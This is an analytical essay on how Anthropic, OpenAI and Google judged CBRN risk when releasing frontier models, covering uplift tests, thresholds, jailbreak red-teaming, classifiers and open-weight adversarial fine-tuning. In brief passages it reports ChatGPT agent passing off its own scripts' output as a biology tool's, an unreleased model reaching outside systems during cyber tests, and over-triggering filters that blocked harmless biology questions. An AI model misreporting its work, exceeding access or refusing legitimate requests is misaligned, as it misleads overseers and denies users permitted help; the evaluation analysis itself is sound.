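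Opus 4 would probably have been released under ASL-3 even with somewhat lower scores. The tests could still have led to ASL-4, but Anthropic ruled that out on the basis of three further tests. In four of six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the level of concern. On questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference smaller than the margin of error. An outside specialist who questioned the model for two days concluded that it was unlikely to give experts a worrying amount of help.

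Anthropic described the move to ASL-3 as precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the launch announcement, added that the policy allows the company to err on the side of caution. That description is a little generous to Anthropic, because the policy required stricter safeguards once the company could not show that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-3.

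Anthropic was less cautious with Sonnet 4 than with Opus 4. Sonnet 4's scores on both long virology tasks fell between 50% and 80%, a range that calls for more testing on Anthropic's scale. The planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further work but did not expect it to change the outcome, and released the model under ASL-2. There were good reasons to think Sonnet 4 was less dangerous than Opus 4, including Deloitte's view that it performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7. But the policy required Anthropic to judge whether Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold, and being weaker than Opus 4 does not show that it was.

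### What the stricter safeguards did

The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's responses in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic focused on making them resist universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because its experts thought an attacker would need help over a long period rather than a single fact.

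Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring systems, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a process for fixing the weaknesses they found. Vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate research. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorize access.

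At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic repeated the biological questions from one of its standard safety tests, the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer, but those questions were simple and openly harmful. Red-teamers had found a small number of jailbreaks that might work, and the company said it had identified fixes for them.

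### Vague thresholds and a company judging itself

Anthropic did more testing than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven AI companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. That is a low bar, however, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported the ASL-3 decision at all.

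"Significantly help" is as vague as other companies' thresholds, and Anthropic's own documents from that month describe the threshold in two different ways. In the policy, a model has to help people create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. In the activation report, it is enough to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. A model that was useful for production but useless for deployment could therefore be under the policy's threshold and over the report's. Deloitte found something close to this, since Opus 4 was much better at some parts of the process than others.

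Anthropic responds that fixed criteria would be worse. Its first policy relied more on tests chosen in advance. The company dropped that approach in October 2024 because, it said, such tests might miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The experience with Opus 4 partly supports this. If Anthropic had applied its planned cutoff mechanically, it would have counted 2.53 as a pass. Using judgment made the company more cautious in this case, but the same freedom would let it dismiss a failing result.

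It also matters who does the judging, because Anthropic pays for the tests, interprets them and profits from the release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published as news of the model came out, emphasized that the US had no binding rules for frontier models and that policies like Anthropic's were voluntary.

Anthropic could point to several checks on its assessment. A separate internal team criticized the testers' report, and Deloitte graded the planning trial. The American and British institutes tested Opus 4 before release and were to receive a lightly redacted copy of the assessment. But none of these groups could stop the release, and the system card does not give the institutes' findings. Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left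 out basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic itself judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

Critics could also point to two changes Anthropic made to the policy shortly before the release. At the end of March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main CBRN danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a stolen model can end up online, where large numbers of people could use it without safeguards.

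### A weaker promise to hold back

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy that governed Opus 4 had from the start included a unilateral commitment by Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked, improve what had not and make its decisions more transparent.

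Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own because the danger to society depends on all developers. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

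The moving baseline, which also complicates measuring uplift, is used here as a reason to relax a commitment. The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may achieve little, and a promise it would break under pressure is worth less than it appears. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise before the situation it feared had arisen, as it acknowledged. A promise to stop is most useful when competitors are tempting the company to continue.

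The CBRN thresholds have changed too. There are now two, and both cover chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold.

The lower threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-1, keeps the old wording about people with basic technical backgrounds but adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models that reach it, the company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so these protections are in effect still a condition of release.

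The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require security against well-resourced attackers. In 2025 Anthropic had expected its own models to need a fourth level of safeguards at the equivalent threshold.

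Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures. But both promises apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a dangerous result in biology would not trigger either of them. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

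Outside scrutiny has since grown. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of it. External review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. If the company wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve. In 2025 the company only had to inform them.

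### The models of 2026

Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model was about cybersecurity, not CBRN weapons. In spring 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive work.

The biological results for Mythos Preview were also worrying, though they were not the reason. *Section 2*, an outside summary of its system card, reports a virology trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and participants with the strongest version of the model averaged 0.68. That is about 2.5 times as high, nearly the same ratio as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the two trials set different tasks, so it doesn't follow that the models were equally helpful. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude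 Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved users and has fewer. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

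Under the 2025 policy, that finding would have required Anthropic to show that the model was sufficiently far below the CBRN-4 threshold or act as though it had crossed it. CBRN-4 covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs, and a model that can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers is at least close to that. By June, the threshold was different. Anthropic had reworded CB-2 on May 26 and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording had focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support.

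The new wording is more precise, and whether a model can replace a world-class expert is easier to test than whether it helps a team "substantially". But the new threshold also seems harder to meet, which makes it hard to see the change as only a clarification. A model could save a good team years of work without replacing its best scientist, and such a model might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

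Anthropic has reported similar findings for later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, with the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Anthropic had been unable to say in 2025 whether Opus 4 could help a novice produce a known weapon, but by September 2026 it said that its newest model could.

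MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the September decision using public evidence. Its *Review of the CB risk determination* noted that, as far as its reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also ran trials with people, so the decision did not depend on automated tests alone. But by September it was using automated tests designed for a weaker model to assess one that it could only just place below the threshold.

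Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the latest pair, released on November 9. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### Conditions on release, but no refusal

Up to the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic had not announced withholding any model from the public because of a CBRN finding. One model did become unavailable for a time. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both versions stopped on June 12, 2026, after the US government issued an export-control directive. Whatever prompted the directive, it came after Anthropic's own checks had cleared the model for release.

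The findings have changed the terms of release. Anthropic released Opus 4 with classifiers that earlier models lacked, and it offers the later models to the public only with biological safeguards. Anyone who wants to use a model's full ability in biology now needs Anthropic's approval.

These conditions inconvenience legitimate users. When Fable 5's filters reacted to a biological question, the system switched to a less capable model, often when the question was a harmless one about symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had therefore come to regard most of the original switches as unnecessary.

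Anthropic had prepared the safeguards for Opus 4 before the test results came in, so it could follow its policy without giving up the launch. That was good planning, and a release policy should work this way most of the time. But no public case so far shows whether the company would hold back a model if CBRN test results required safeguards that were not ready.

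## ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss: a hosted release and an open-weight release

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which runs on the company's own servers. It added strict biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. Nineteen days later, it published gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI had concluded that even a skilled adversary could not make the larger one dangerous enough to need those safeguards. No American law required OpenAI to test either release, though the EU's AI Act covers open-weight models that pose systemic risks.

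### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made both decisions under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy it had revised in April. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research.

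OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons. It demoted them to a "research category" in April 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For chemical weapons, the company uses its biology tests as an indicator because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The tests that decide a release therefore mostly cover biology, one of the four CBRN domains.

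A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must also meet a stricter standard for protecting the weights.

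A model counts as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can, when connected to the right tools, carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each model and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, the company can order slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can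 reverse it.

### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI had seen a High rating coming. Its executives expected upcoming models to reach that level soon, Fortune (2025) reported in June.

ChatGPT agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code, so it is better than a plain chatbot at collecting scattered information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. These were the main results:

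| Test | Level for comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of making a biological weapon | Experts, about 20% | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average human, 40% | Above, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 open questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert, 42%; expert consensus, 54% | Below both, but the best of the models tested |
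| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80th-percentile expert, 63%; expert consensus, 80% | Between the two |
| Ten very hard questions that depend on literature search | o3, an earlier OpenAI model, 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

The expert figure for the written questions comes from OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

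OpenAI could learn little from the virology questions, since even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat the human average. The protocol questions mattered more, because o3 had already passed an expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests, as noted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the protocol result depended on how thoroughly OpenAI removed contamination, meaning answers the model could look up. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3, just above the median expert, and the score fell below the median expert's after the company removed more contamination.

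SecureBio asked the literature questions in the last row. It found that the agent was about as good as o3 at most tasks but better at those that required many sources, an ability SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent did less well with specialized software. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote its own substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as the tool's.

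SecureBio's work also shows that a test can easily underestimate a model. Partway through the testing, the agent began answering some questions after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It scored below o3 on those questions, apparently because of a change to the product rather than a lack of knowledge.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with the unrestricted model. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students and researchers moving between fields. They said inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. For the Critical level, specialists from Signature Science asked the model to help design new threats. They found that it summarized published research well but gave no significant uplift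 beyond existing resources.

### A High rating without proof

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High. Anthropic had similarly applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI's earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was somewhat better. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," OpenAI wrote in the system card, but together such increases could put a model over the threshold.

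That is a sensible way to handle a threshold that nobody can locate precisely. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a company that waits for proof that one has crossed the threshold might never act. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a precautionary approach that other developers could copy.

OpenAI's framework and system card describe the threshold differently. Under the framework, a model meets it by helping a novice create a known threat. Under the system card, the model must help the novice acquire or create the threat and also deploy it. Anthropic's documents on Opus 4 had a similar inconsistency. The outside experts thought people with laboratory experience would benefit most, which also raises the question of whether novices are the right people to worry about. OpenAI partly addressed this by adding a scenario in which the model helps experts with known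 threats, and by designing its safeguards for that scenario too.

### Safeguards that depend on hosting

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about the riskier kinds of legitimate biology. Two other AI models check everything that passes through the system. One quickly picks out anything about biology, and the other determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans accounts that seek help with weapons and may notify the police in extreme cases. It was building a program to offer vetted researchers a less restricted version.

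None of these layers is reliable alone. On difficult questions from expert red-teamers, the model's training produced a safe answer 88% of the time. On another deliberately hard set, the second checker caught 84% of the material it should have blocked, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose to block some legitimate users so that the system would miss less.

Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs tried to get around the safeguards and submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The British AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant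 than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI also ran two days of the red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every red-teamer's account.

OpenAI also gave people without a background in biology two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons. Each person took one quiz with ordinary internet resources alone and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. People using the agent averaged 50.5% on one quiz, compared with 44.7% for those without it, and 36.9% on the other, compared with 37.8%.

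OpenAI designed this study to detect only a large effect, and it found none. The scores make a large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. On the quiz where the agent's users did better, the published margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. The participants also used the product with its safeguards on. The quizzes are therefore useful evidence about the release but poor evidence about whether the model was High, because the lack of a large effect could be due to either an unhelpful underlying model or effective safeguards.

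*ChatGPT Agent*, an online critique of the system card, objected that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own High security standard for protecting the weights, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

### Why filters cannot guard downloadable weights

Nearly all these safeguards depend on users reaching the model through OpenAI's servers. Once OpenAI publishes the weights, people can run the model themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model needs a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI never sees questions asked this way, so it cannot block an answer or ban the person asking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing, and that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

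OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, and downloaded copies of the model keep this kind of protection. The filtering seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in the same way.

So the decision to publish was the only dependable point of control. A low score from the model as released might only reflect refusals that someone could remove, so OpenAI asked how capable an adversary could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It assumed a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's own researchers acted as that group and did not release the modified version.

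### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It still scored below the median expert on the protocol questions. OpenAI had also written a new test from 52 laboratory protocols that were not available online, and no model reached the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%.

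The margin may have been thin. OpenAI had not rated o3 as High, but less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss it had described its previous models as on the cusp of that rating. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an adversary could achieve, and OpenAI's framework treats every such test as a lower bound on capability. If users get more out of ChatGPT agent than the testers did, OpenAI can tighten the filters. It can't do that for gpt-oss, so it has to rely on the margin having been wide enough.

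OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. On most tests, at least one of them scored close to the modified gpt-oss.

The research paper is a little less reassuring than the model card. It describes the modified gpt-oss as generally the most capable of the open models, with a statistically significant lead on the unpublished protocols, and concludes that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. But OpenAI had not modified the rival models or given them the same web access, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage.

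### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished protocols and reported more clearly when a model had failed a question because it refused to answer. SecureBio also tested the modified model and found it generally stronger than DeepSeek's but less reliable and thorough than o3.

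The review had a narrow scope. According to METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The definition of the adversary also left out some cases, such as a well-funded biology company that improved the model for its own work and then published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI made it remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR did not change its conclusions.

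METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not clearly defined High. METR asked which expert scores a model would have to beat, and OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The reviewers could therefore help improve the tests but could not check whether the results supported the decision. The undisclosed thresholds matter because gpt-oss fell short mainly on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. One recommendation was to drop the older protocol test from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a safety signal the other tests did not.

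### Does the accepted level drift upward?

Comparing each new open model with the existing ones can miss a large cumulative gain. If developers regard a gain of 3 points on a biology test as too small to matter, ten such releases in a row would make the best open model 30 points better, even though no developer considered any single release a significant advance.

Other companies' releases changed the comparison while OpenAI was carrying it out. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss 3 to 5 points better on average across its automated tests. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released their models, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that these were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, although the model itself had not become safer.

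Wallace and colleagues accept the objection. They argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. Otherwise, a series of releases could take open models to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI did apply an absolute test to gpt-oss when it asked whether an adversary could raise the model to High. Because OpenAI defines High relative to the tools available in 2021, a rival's release should not change the threshold.

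This is a good answer as long as the threshold doesn't change, but outsiders can't check that because OpenAI has not published the scores behind it. METR suggested a workable compromise in which a developer could update its thresholds as new tests appear, but would share them with the public or outside reviewers before using them to judge a model.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. The last condition makes sense for a hosted model but would mean little for an open-weight one, since users can remove either company's safeguards.

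OpenAI's two decisions that summer are also in tension. It reasoned that small advances add up and that it should act on ChatGPT agent before it had proof, yet it took some comfort from how small an advance gpt-oss was. The decisions are compatible, because the agent was better than o3 on some important tests and gpt-oss was mostly worse. But OpenAI could still correct a mistake about the agent after release, while it could never recall the gpt-oss weights, so a wider safety margin made more sense for gpt-oss. Publishing the weights has real benefits, such as letting outsiders study the model and run it privately. These may justify some risk, but they do not explain why OpenAI should be less cautious in judging the dangers of gpt-oss.

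### Open models from China

All three models in OpenAI's comparison came from Chinese companies, so those companies' release decisions helped determine how much added risk OpenAI considered acceptable. OpenAI had to use jailbreaks to get the models to answer its weapons questions, so they had at least some training to refuse.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cyberattacks and on biology that could be used for good or harm. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model's capability trailed that of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, from Anthropic and OpenAI, by just a few months, but it refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test.

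Skilled users could have removed the refusals themselves, but a model that never refuses is also available to novices who lack that skill, the group most company thresholds are about. If such models stay a few months behind the leading ones, safeguards on a hosted model will mostly delay misuse. The delay may be valuable if governments use it to improve defenses such as the screening of DNA orders. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and called for more investment in protecting society against biological threats.

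### The rules after GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI kept using the precautionary approach for its hosted models. In August 2025 it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its decisions.

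By August 2026 OpenAI considered the Preparedness Framework outdated because of hacking rather than biology. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said that the team still existed.

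OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity and released the model to the public. It might likewise release a model that reached Critical in biology once it was satisfied with improved safeguards.

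SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, suggest that one of the weaknesses SecureBio saw in 2025 has largely gone. ChatGPT agent could not install a biological design tool, while the newer model could rebuild published biological AI tools. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only a rough measure of progress. OpenAI also restored the refusals that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost, which it could not have done for weights it had already published.

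In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. These tests examine whether a model deceives people or goes beyond what they have authorized. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a commercially important model over poor test results, but it does not show what the company would do about a worrying result on biological weapons.

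OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI called them an aspiration for AI.

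OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes reviews before staff can use a new model and again before the public can. During research, the main aim is to contain the model. Once staff are using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. It adds protections against misuse by customers at public release. This order is reasonable for CBRN weapons, because outsiders cannot misuse a hosted model before they have access to it, unless they steal the weights. A stolen model would present the same problem as gpt-oss, but might be far more capable.

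## Gemini: warning thresholds and the published safety report

Google tests its Gemini models against a danger threshold for CBRN weapons and a lower warning threshold that a model should reach first. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the warning threshold. It released the model with extra safeguards before determining whether the model had also reached the danger threshold. That spring, critics had accused Google of breaking its promises because it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before publishing any safety report. No US law required Google to run the tests or publish the report.

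### The critical level and the alert threshold

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has updated it three times since, most recently in April 2026, according to its own list. The framework relies on "critical capability levels". To set one, Google's staff trace the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm and identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

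Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single critical level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is measured against a fixed baseline of a world without generative AI.

A company that tests only occasionally may find out too late that a model has passed a critical level. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reaches one. The alert threshold is the test result that triggers the warning, and the gap between it and the critical level is a safety buffer.

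Suppose a test has a 100-point scale and the critical level is 80. If models improve by 4 points a month and Google tests every three months, a model can gain 12 points between tests. The alert threshold must be no higher than 68, because a model scoring just under 68 could be at 80 by the next test. Even with a threshold of 68, the warning might come just as the model reaches the critical level. If engineers need two months to build safeguards, the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover five months of progress.

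| Improvement per month | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Margin needed | Highest safe alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3 months | None | 12 points | 68 |
| 4 points | 3 months | 2 months | 20 points | 60 |
| 8 points | 3 months | 2 months | 40 points | 40 |
| 8 points | 1 month | 2 months | 24 points | 56 |

More frequent testing recovers some of the margin, but the engineers still need their two months. If testers also miss 5 points of ability that a determined user could bring out, the threshold has to drop by another 5 points. But a lower threshold sets off more false alarms.

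Real progress is less regular than this. In November 2025, Google found no significant difference between Deep Think and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio found that the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the first model to outscore every human expert who had taken the test. A buffer based on the average rate of progress can be too small for a jump like that. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up, but the framework gives no score that counts as an alert for CBRN weapons. The decision can also draw on expert judgment.

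### What an alert can stop

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.

A model at the critical level needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before general release. The body may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It may also consider rival models, because Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public with few safeguards. So although Google uses a fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is, its release decision can still depend on a baseline that moves as rivals release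 their own models.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, identifies two main changes in the April 2026 update. Google added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. It also raised its recommended security for models at the critical level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. Anthropic had narrowed its standard on insiders a year earlier. Google can still accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

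### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think

Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, launched in late March 2025, was below the critical level. The AI Agent Index, a public database, quotes Google's finding that the model produced detailed technical knowledge of biology, radiology and nuclear matters, but that no Gemini model could "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottlenecks. The finding did not change the release. The Future of Life Institute noted that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

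However, Google ran its full tests on Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it did so because the model might be an exceptional advance on 2.5 Pro. The tests included multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that specialists marked, and expert red-teaming. Google's own staff asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons, so the chemical evidence came largely from outside testers.

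Google concluded that Deep Think gave uplift at some stages of some attack scenarios and had reached the alert threshold. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. In the meantime, it released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, and penalties for abusive accounts. Red-teamers tested these safeguards, and Google argued in an internal safety case that they dealt with the risks.

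This was the same precaution that Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that summer. An alert is supposed to arrive while a model is still some way below the critical level, but Google's first CBRN alert was for a model that Google could not show was below it, so the alert gave little early warning. Google was able to release Deep Think at once only because it had the safeguards ready.

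### A stronger model below the alert threshold

In September 2025 Google rewrote the critical level. The old version applied to a model that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one also covers better-resourced attackers, but is based on additional expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as on what the model can do. Google acknowledges that such estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

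Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives the first CBRN results under the new rules. Google had concluded from later analysis that Deep Think was below the critical level after all. Gemini 3 Pro was below even the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that the American and British institutes had used in 2024.

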